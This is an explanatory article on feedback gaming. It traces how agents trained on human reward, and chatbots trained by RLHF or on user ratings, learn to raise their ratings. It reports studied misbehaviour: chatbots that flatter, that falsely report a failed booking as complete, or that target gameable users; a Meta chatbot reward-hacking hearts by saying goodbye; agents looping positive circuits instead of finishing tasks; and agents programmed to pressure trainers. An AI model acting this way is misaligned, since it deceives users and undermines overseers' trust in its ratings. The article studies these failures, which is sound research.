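# Feedback gaming, from agents shaped by human trainers to models trained on live user ratings

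## What does it mean to train a system on people's ratings?

Feedback gaming is learned behaviour that raises the ratings people give a system in a way its designers did not intend. The rating may be a keypress from someone watching a simulated robot, a contractor's choice between two paragraphs, or a thumbs-up from a ChatGPT user. Training on such ratings makes a system better at getting them. Often it gets them by serving people better, but it can also get them by flattering people or falsely reporting that a job is done. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for chatbots that learn from their users. Feedback gaming can also occur in older and simpler systems, including the agents that people trained by reward and punishment between about 2000 and 2015 and the recommender systems that choose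 what a news feed or video site shows next.

### How a program learns from reward

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical score (the reward). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. The room's temperature is the state, and turning the heater on or off is the action. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It starts out close to random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that have brought more reward, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and stays off when it is warm.

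Rewards often arrive some time after the action that produced them; a cold room takes a while to warm up. The algorithm therefore aims at a sum of present and future rewards, and a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much the later ones count:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value. At 0.9 it keeps about 35%. At 0 it counts for nothing, and the learning is myopic. The designer's choice of γ affects gaming, because a fully myopic learner gains nothing from a trick that lowers approval now and raises it later.

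The thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer. Nobody has a comparable formula for a helpful answer or a well-scrambled egg, so designers let people supply the score. The egg example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In the most direct arrangement, a person watches the agent and gives reward or punishment as it acts. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls this interactive shaping, and calls the signal human reward.

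Knox and Stone also draw a distinction that is central to feedback gaming, between the task objective, which is what the trainer wants done, and the learning objective, which is the quantity the algorithm tries to maximize, such as the expected sum of future human reward. In their example, a person wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards every movement toward her and nothing else. Her task objective is for the robot to reach her, but the algorithm has access only to the rewards, and in some settings the behaviour that collects the most reward does not bring the robot to her. An agent can therefore do very well by its learning objective and badly by the task objective, and they report many such cases from their own experiments.

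### Who does the rating

The trainers in Knox and Stone's grid-world experiments watched a simulated robot find its way through 30 squares, making a move about every 800 milliseconds. They pressed one key to send +1 and another to send −1. A trainer can see practically everything that matters to the task: where the robot is, which way it last moved, and where the goal is. Feedback can be frequent because the trainer can respond to every move and press repeatedly for emphasis. Human reaction times make it less clear which move a keypress refers to, so the software spreads each keypress over several recent moves. There is normally one trainer per agent, so it is usually clear who is rating. Cobot, an early agent that took rewards from many members of a text-based online community, was an exception.

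This arrangement does not scale to large systems. An agent that needs thousands of hours of practice would need a person at the keyboard throughout, which Christiano and colleagues judged prohibitively expensive. Instead, they had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The network gives each clip a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, so a clip that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The agent then practised against the predicted scores, and people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. Knox and Stone's agents had also learned to predict their trainers' keypresses, but on far simpler tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues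 (2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3. They first trained it on answers that people had written, then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of its outputs, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score on the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert explains that it is now one of several stages in training chatbots, alongside the imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

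The raters in RLHF are mostly paid annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whose rankings covered some 33,000 prompts, many of them written by OpenAI's customers. Annotators see alternative answers side by side, which users seldom do, but they can't see whether the advice worked and often don't know what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. The annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) wrote their own prompts before choosing between two responses, so they didn't have to guess what the writer wanted. However, Lambert mentions an open question about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, since this could encourage sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise beyond what the facts warrant.

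Annotators rate only the sample of answers that a company pays for, and the reward model predicts ratings for the rest. The standard reward model receives a prompt and an answer but no information about who judged them, so the language model is trained on the raters' combined preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists, among the presumptions behind the method, that a single model can represent many people's preferences by aggregating them.

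Users of a live product rate it for free, and they are the people it is meant for, but they rarely give explicit ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on heart reactions, which users leave by pressing and holding a message, and found that about one message in a thousand gets one. The hearts are also a skewed sample. They are concentrated in chats about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and people often use them to close a conversation. Signals that don't require users to rate anything are much more plentiful. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chat models, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) recorded, among other things, whether the user wrote back within ten minutes, which gives a yes or no for almost every response. But they found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering,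 and they kept annotators' preferences as the main training signal.

Users know what they wanted, which annotators may have to guess. But Williams and colleagues point out that users do not see everything a chatbot does, such as a failed call to a booking tool, and may give a good rating to advice whose harm appears much later.

Chatbots can also tell users apart more easily than annotators. They can do this from the conversation, even without a name or account number. Han and colleagues' reward model received up to ten turns of history along with each response, and some products also store a memory of earlier chats. Training can therefore teach a model which kinds of answers get a thumbs-up from which kinds of users. This matters most for what Williams and colleagues call gameable users, from whom a system can get good ratings by harmful or deceptive means.

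Companies can combine user ratings with other reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, describes a mixture of signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's guidelines, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

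### Four ways to raise a rating

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The score can rise because the system gets better at predicting or because its users become more predictable. The designers specified a result but not how to achieve it, and when people give the score, there are at least four ways to raise it.

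Ideally, a system earns higher ratings by doing the task better. For example, a travel assistant books the right flight at the right price, and the customer presses thumbs-up.

The assistant can also change what the customer sees or believes. Suppose the booking fails, but the assistant reports that it went through. The customer cannot see the error and presses thumbs-up long before reaching the airport. Williams and colleagues simulated this situation in their experiments.

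The customer's preferences may also change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. Alice need not be mistaken about the facts, as the airline customer was, but she now wants something that her earlier self might have found horrifying.

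The set of people who rate can change even if no individual does. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory stories appeal to readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. Suppose five readers score the outlet 9 out of 10 and five score it 3, for an average of 6. If the five unhappy readers leave, the average rises to 9, even though the outlet serves no reader better than before.

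Influence on people is not always a fault. A good argument changes what people want, and Krueger and colleagues say they do not wish to prevent that. Carroll and colleagues make a related point with a formal model in which an AI system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist who then enjoys conspiracy content. The influence looks plainly illegitimate, but they can make it seem desirable by changing the story and keeping the mathematics the same. To judge whether a system is gaming its raters, someone therefore has to specify what the system was for, as well as how it got its high ratings.

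### What counts as feedback gaming

To show that a system is gaming feedback, one needs evidence that the behaviour raises the rating, that the designers did not intend the rating to be raised that way, and that the system learned the behaviour because it raised the rating. The system need not plan anything or mean to deceive. Reward hacking is a wider term, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses for agents that exploit loopholes in any reward, including one computed by a video game. In feedback gaming, the loophole lies in what people can see, what they like or which of them respond.

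Cause is usually the hardest of the three to establish. A chatbot might flatter because the text it first learned from contains a lot of flattery, and a recommender system might drive readers away by accident. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance predicts, and otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden if, for instance, a myopic algorithm doesn't take later rewards into account. Showing that flattery would improve the score is therefore not enough to establish that the incentive caused it. A more convincing test is to repeat the training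 with more or less weight on the rating and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of their chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts: 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In live tests, with at least a million prompts per version, the share of messages that received a heart rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the heavy one, from 0.1% to 0.128%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavy one. The heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues describe this unwanted behavior as reward hacking. They also found its likely origin in the training data, where messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.

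Intention and cause are therefore well supported in this case, but most of the 28% rise in the heart rate must have come from something other than goodbyes. If messages with goodbyes were still twice as likely to get a heart, two more of them per hundred messages would raise the rate by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think the main change was in tone, with responses becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heavily weighted version also lost 16% on the helpfulness score. Whether the cheerfulness was gaming too depends on whether Meta wanted a warmer chatbot for its own sake or only as a sign that people were getting what they came for.

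## What did early experiments find when people trained agents by reward?

In May 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs began training a chat program called Cobot on its users' reactions by letting members of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, reward and punish it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) describe in *Cobot* what it learned over the next five months.

### An agent with 254 trainers

Members of LambdaMOO play characters who walk between rooms, talk by typing, and use typed verbs for gestures such as a hug. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. When it arrived in September 1999, it only responded to people, mostly by answering questions about who interacted with whom. The experiment let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions: saying nothing, raising a topic from sports or politics (in four ways),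 starting a "roll call" (in two ways), remarking on the atmosphere in the room, or introducing two people. A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game in which somebody announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who agrees joins in.

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. The software also counted some verbs that people already used on each other, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker rewards and punishments. It credited all feedback to Cobot's latest unprompted action. This caused some errors because people occasionally rewarded Cobot for answering a question instead.

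A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each action in each state. Isbell and colleagues learned a separate value function for each user, from that user's feedback alone, rather than a single one for the whole community. They then mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. They thought Cobot could not learn unless it took account of who was present, because people's tastes differed so much. Data were also scarce, and a single model tracking some 250 people would have learned too slowly to hold anyone's interest. They also expected a few enthusiasts to give far more feedback than everyone else, and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved toward the rest.

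Between May 10 and October 10, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, and 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. By comparison, users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to one message in a thousand. Most Cobot users lost interest quickly. Of the 254, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. For most users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random choice.

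A handful of devoted trainers were exceptions. One of them, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback on 594 actions and clearly loved roll calls. The policy Cobot learned for User M chose a roll call with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for random choice. User S, with 69 feedback events, preferred remarks about the room, and the policy for User S chose those with probability 0.38 instead of 0.11. In the Living Room, Cobot mixed the policies for everyone present, but its behaviour still shifted strongly toward roll calls when User M came in and became more even again when User M left.

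A few of the learned policies also depended on circumstances. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, where Cobot was usually alone, and had different preferences there.

Cobot had therefore learned to treat people differently according to who they were. A system also needs this ability if it is to single out users whose feedback it can game. Cobot's designers had intended it to treat people differently, and User M got more of something they liked.

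### Why Cobot's rewards fell

Cobot's average reward fell, although rising average reward is the usual sign that reinforcement learning is working. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. First, people's tastes changed. LambdaMOO's members valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later irritate them. Second, satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Once Cobot behaved as they wanted, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

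The evidence that feedback declined is stronger than the evidence that users' tastes drifted. Users M and S both gave less feedback of either kind over the months, even though Cobot's policies matched their tastes. But these are only two people, and they may have grown tired of training. The claim about drifting tastes comes from the researchers' experience as members of the community, and they say it is difficult to quantify.

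Average reward was a poor measure of how well Cobot served people. If Cobot had pleased User M perfectly and User M had stopped responding, its average reward would have been the same as if no one had been in the room.

### What trainers mean by a reward

Isbell and colleagues mostly studied what the agent learned, while Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied the people teaching it. They asked 18 volunteers to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The volunteers could teach only by dragging the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and +1, and they could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie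 could do alone at the end. Seventeen of the 18 succeeded.

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people also used them as guidance. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie. Nothing useful had happened to the object yet, so the reward could only have meant "pick this up". Sophie's learning algorithm could not represent a reward for a future action. It applied every message to the current state of the kitchen, whatever the trainer had clicked on.

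People were also more generous than a reinforcement learning algorithm assumes. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive. Most trainers gave more rewards than punishments even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie behaved correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, that Sophie improved and deserved more praise. Some trainers said they believed the agent would learn better from positive feedback. Trainers may also have favoured rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to punishment, so it seemed to have no effect. If an agent adds up rewards over time, surplus praise can create a positive circuit, a loop of behaviour that earns more reward than finishing the task.

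The trainers changed their methods as they came to understand the learner. Many tried clicking on objects early on but gave up, telling the researchers that it "did not seem to be working". The algorithm was in fact ignoring the clicks. Trainers averaged 0.77 feedback messages per action over the whole session, and they gave more as training went on. Thomaz and colleagues had expected a decline, as with Cobot. In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response.

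The two results may be compatible. Sophie's trainers had a paid task and stopped when they thought it was done, so they spent little time watching an agent that already knew what to do. Cobot's trainers spent months with such an agent. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, describes a similar pattern in earlier research on training agents by human reward, with people giving plenty of feedback early in training and very little afterwards.

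### TAMER: predicting the trainer

Cobot and Sophie both tried to collect as much human reward as possible over time, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with points in a game. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that this was unnecessary because a trainer who presses a key has already considered where the move will lead, so the keypress judges the whole move, including its later effects. The agent only needs to predict which move the trainer will like best and then make it. Their framework, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), is fully myopic, meaning that the agent ignores future rewards (γ = 0).

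TAMER assumes that the trainer has some function $H(s,a)$ that gives the feedback for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent doesn't know $H$, so it maintains an estimate, $\hat{H}$. At each step, the program adds up the keypresses since the previous step to get a number $h$. If $h$ is zero it learns nothing, since the trainer may be distracted or already satisfied. Otherwise it compares $h$ with its prediction and corrects the prediction by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error. In simplified form:

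$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,h - \hat{H}(s,a)\,]$$

The agent then observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It needs no separate mechanism for trying new actions, because if the trainer keeps punishing a bad action, its predicted feedback eventually drops below that of another action, and the agent tries that one.

A complication arises when the agent acts faster than people can respond. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone therefore used a probability distribution $f$ for the trainer's reaction time and divided the credit for a keypress accordingly. An action that started $t_i$ seconds before the keypress and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the share

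$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. An action that began 0.45 seconds before the keypress and ended 0.30 seconds before it would get 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. The best earlier method in Knox and Stone's comparison had reached 5 lines by then, and most of the others had not started to improve. But after thousands of games, methods that searched directly for good policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the TAMER agents ever did. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people learned faster at first than a standard algorithm tuned to do well over 20 attempts, but the two were later about equal. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse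 than the algorithm.

Knox and Stone measured success by lines cleared and time taken. The learning algorithm never used these measures, so they could check how well the agents did the task independently of the trainers' approval. In these two games, agents learned to play by learning to please their trainers.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later applied the approach to a harder problem, the Atari game Bowling. It used a deep neural network for $\hat{H}$ so that the agent could learn from the game's pixels. After fifteen minutes of human feedback, the agent often scored higher than its trainer.

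### The same move can earn praise or punishment

TAMER's prediction is most useful if the trainer's standards stay the same. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves, but did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

The researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had, showed them examples of all three behaviours, and had them rate every step on a scale from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats. The dog followed a script and did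 not learn from the ratings. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group, and in the third it took the detour.

All participants therefore saw the same first step in the third round. Participants whose dog had been bad rated that step 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. This is called policy-dependent feedback, meaning that the rating of an action depends on how well the agent has been behaving.

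A fixed reward function cannot represent this, because it gives the same number for the same step every time. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning calls the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ now and following the current policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from following the current policy throughout. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that always walks through the green squares, but 6 − 10 = −4 for one that always takes the shortest safe route.

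| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour, with the invented values | Average feedback in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +6 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | −4 | −10.8 |

The advantage correctly predicts that people will praise a bad dog for taking the detour and punish a good dog for it. Its prediction for the middle row is less accurate. A dog that takes the detour every time is doing no worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet the participants who saw this dog punished it at least as much as others punished a good dog that got worse. They had seen the shortest route and knew it was the goal, so they may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with that route as well as with its own past. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that it follows this formula.

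The formula does explain why satisfied trainers stop giving feedback. As an agent learns to choose the best action nearly every time, that action becomes its usual behaviour, and the action's advantage shrinks to zero. By this account, User M gave less feedback over time because Cobot's roll calls were no longer an improvement on its usual behaviour.

### COACH: learning from praise that fades

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for such feedback and called it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates whether each went better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy and $f$ for the trainer's feedback, each update is

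$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) includes a convergence proof for a variant of the algorithm. However, a trainer would need to know the agent's policy to give exact advantages, and real trainers have to guess it from what they see.

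The difference between COACH and TAMER showed up when MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With TAMER, they first rewarded it for staying near the ball, using many rapid button presses, and then rewarded it for driving forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The rapid presses had led TAMER to predict a large reward for staying, so a single press lowered the prediction. A trainer who praises less as the agent improves can therefore undo what the agent has learned under TAMER, whereas under COACH any praise strengthens the behaviour.

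COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The only trainer in these demonstrations was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately used the training methods that COACH was designed for. An untrained person might see a smaller difference.

An agent would also gain nothing from repeating a loop if feedback matched the advantage exactly. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so a loop yields no net reward once it becomes a habit. But the feedback from Sophie's trainers was 70% positive and did not average to zero. Trainers who compare an agent with how it behaved a few minutes ago will give more praise than punishment while it is improving, but Sophie's trainers did so before they could see much improvement. Their praise seems to have been partly a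 comparison with earlier behaviour and partly encouragement.

### What trainers see changes what they teach

Trainers respond to what they can see of the agent, and designers decide what to show them. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tested how much this matters by having 51 people train TAMER agents to play Tetris over the internet, for as long as they liked over seven days. One group saw only the game. A second also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game. The third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, which the software calculated from how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback.

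| What trainers saw | Trainers | Feedback compared with game only | Average lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Game and performance | 16 | +165% | 1,241.8 |
| Game and uncertainty | 19 | +390% | 645.1 |

Both charts made people give significantly more feedback. The group that gave the most feedback trained the worst agents, though with so few trainers the differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant. Neither chart affected the learning algorithm directly, so any real difference in skill must have come from the trainers' feedback.

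Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a saying from management, "you get what you measure". In their account, trainers tried to improve whichever measure they saw, lines cleared or the agent's uncertainty. Any feedback on a board, good or bad, reduced the agent's measured uncertainty about similar boards. As support, they found that the uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many where feedback was unlikely to help. They did not test the trainers' motives directly. If their explanation is right, the trainers in the uncertainty group were themselves pursuing a score that differed from the task objective.

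### Co-adaptation without manipulation

In co-adaptation, the agent adjusts to the trainer's feedback while the trainer adjusts the feedback to the agent. The experiments found both. Trainers changed how much feedback they gave, what kinds of messages they sent, and whether they praised or punished the same action, but their goals mostly stayed the same. For example, Sophie's trainers wanted a cake throughout the session. A change in someone's ratings is therefore poor evidence of a change in what they want.

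LambdaMOO is a partial exception, because Cobot did affect what people there cared about. It told users how they ranked among its favourite "playmates", the people who interacted with it most. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that users began competing to move up the list, which the researchers had not foreseen. One boasted of having "worked SO hard" to overtake a rival. Others complained that Cobot had made the Living Room noisier. But this influence was not feedback gaming, because the researchers had programmed the rankings by hand before the reward experiment began, so Cobot had not learned to offer them to earn rewards.

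None of these studies showed an agent manipulating its trainers, and most of the agents would have found it hard to learn. A TAMER agent is fully myopic, so it gains nothing by influencing later feedback. Sophie's algorithm did value future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.75, but it had information only about the kitchen, not the trainer. Cobot had the best opportunity, because its algorithm passed credit back to earlier actions and its information about each user included how often people had recently used verbs such as "grin" and "smile". In principle, it could have learned to put people in a good mood first and collect rewards afterwards. But it had very little data from which to learn such a strategy, and for most users its choices barely depended on circumstances. Isbell and colleagues do not report looking for manipulation, however, so their results cannot rule it out.

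In an experiment from *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed a TAMER agent to put pressure on its trainer by choosing moves it predicted were worse whenever feedback became sparse. Li and colleagues call these agents "manipulative" and report that the agents received feedback more often than ordinary TAMER agents but performed worse. An agent whose score rose with the amount of feedback it received would have had an incentive to learn this strategy on its own.

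## How can an agent earn more approval by doing its task worse?

An agent doesn't need to influence its trainer to collect far more reward than the trainer intended. If a trainer rewards a robot only for steps toward her and doesn't penalize steps away, the robot can step forward for a reward, step back, and step forward again for another. By repeating this loop, called a positive circuit, the robot earns reward for as long as training lasts but never reaches her.

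Programmers had run into such loops in the 1990s, in rewards they wrote themselves. Knox and Stone connected them to human trainers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). They argued that the problem arises when a generous trainer teaches an agent with a high discount factor to reach a goal in an episodic task, where reaching the goal ends both the attempt and the reward. They found that of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines a game. The other trainer gave equal amounts.

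### What a loop is worth

If a loop brings an average reward of $r$ per step and the agent can repeat it forever, its discounted value is

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

Knox and Stone give the example of a loop that yields an average reward of 0.5 per step. The robot above gets this average if each step forward brings +1 and each step back brings 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the loop's total discounted reward is about 50.

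For comparison, imagine a path of 19 steps to the goal, the length of the shortest route in Knox and Stone's grid world. The rewards here are invented for illustration: +1 for every step and a bonus of 10 on the last one. The path is worth

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{19}}{1-\gamma} + 10\,\gamma^{18}$$

| Discount factor γ | Loop | Path to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 26 |
| 1 | no limit | 29 |

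The trainer's feedback is the same in every row. When the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent does best by walking to the goal, but at 0.99 it does best by never getting there. With these numbers, the best choice changes at a γ of about 0.978.

A trainer could try to make reaching the goal worth more than the loop by giving a bigger reward there. At γ = 0.99, the last step would have to be worth about 50 presses of the reward key. At γ = 1, no finite reward is big enough. The trainer could also punish each step back as heavily as they reward each step forward, which would make this loop worthless. But they would have to do the same for every loop the agent could find, and Knox and Stone suspected that this would feel very unnatural to people.

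### Nineteen trainers and a car that stopped arriving

Knox and Stone tested whether real trainers' feedback contains such loops. They took 19 reward models, each fitted to the keypresses of one person who had trained a TAMER agent on Mountain Car, and used the frozen models' predictions to reward new agents. For each model, they tried 15 discount factors from 0 to 1 and gave the agent 4,000 attempts at each. An attempt ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps.

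At γ = 1, the agents for all 19 models ended with the worst possible performance, using up the 400 steps without reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, the same happened for 18 of the 19. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each went round roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

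These agents often did well for a while before their performance quickly fell to the minimum, so a designer who had stopped training early might have seen nothing wrong.

The experiment gives unusually clear evidence of cause, because only the discount factor changed while each reward model stayed fixed. But the approval was only predicted. The 19 people had trained fully myopic agents and never saw a car drive in circles. If they had seen that, they might have stopped rewarding it.

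### What live trainers did about it

Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained the agent they were watching. They recruited ten people online for each of five discount factors and asked them to teach a robot to find water in the 30-square grid world as fast as possible. After they removed faulty logs and people who gave almost no feedback, 42 trainers remained. Training stopped once the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps.

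The software recalculated the value of every square about forty times per move, so the robot's behaviour was always close to the best possible for the current reward model. Any failure therefore came from the reward it was maximizing, not from poor planning.

Agents succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, to compare how many agents reached the goal all five times.

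| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Difference from γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | not significant (p = 0.44) |
| 0.9 | 10 | significant (p = 0.03) |
| 0.99 | 7 | not reported |
| 1 | 7 | significant (p = 0.0006) |

The groups are small, but the effect at γ = 1 is too large to put down to chance.

Trainers adjusted their feedback to how their agents behaved. At γ = 0, all of them gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Within each group, the trainers whose agents never reached the goal had the highest ratios of reward to punishment, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the agents that get the most reward are the ones doing best.

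Turning to punishment often failed to prevent positive circuits, which are loops that earn an agent more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone searched each trainer's final reward model and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 (83%). Half of the trainers who had mostly punished still created one, as did all ten trainers in the γ = 0 group. The γ = 0 group's feedback would have trapped an agent that looked further ahead, but it didn't trap their own agents because those considered only the immediate reward.

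### Rewards as messages

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, offer an explanation of why people create these loops. They imagine an owner who gives her dog, Fido, a biscuit each time he takes a step along the path to the house. She means the biscuit to tell him that the step was right. Once Fido has understood this, he learns almost nothing new from a tenth biscuit for the same step. But if he is just collecting biscuits, the tenth is worth as much as the first, and he can get it by walking back and starting again.

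Ho and colleagues modelled both kinds of learner. One kind maximizes the discounted sum of feedback, as in the calculations above. The other treats feedback as evidence about the target policy $\pi^*$, the behaviour that the teacher has in mind, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. With Ho and colleagues' settings, a reward of +1 is about seven times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. After a hundred such rewards for stepping forward, this learner assigns a very high probability to that action being right, but the rewards give it no reason to step back.

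In the first experiment, 39 people helped train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They rated each of the 24 possible moves on a scale from an electric shock to treats. Each move came from a different dog, so nobody was responding to a dog's history. Ho and colleagues also asked participants which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would accept. Judged by those answers, 36 of the 39 had given ratings that would let a dog gain by repeating at least one loop. Results were similar in a second version with only physical feedback, such as taps and biscuits (36 of 40 people), or only scolding and praise (35 of 40).

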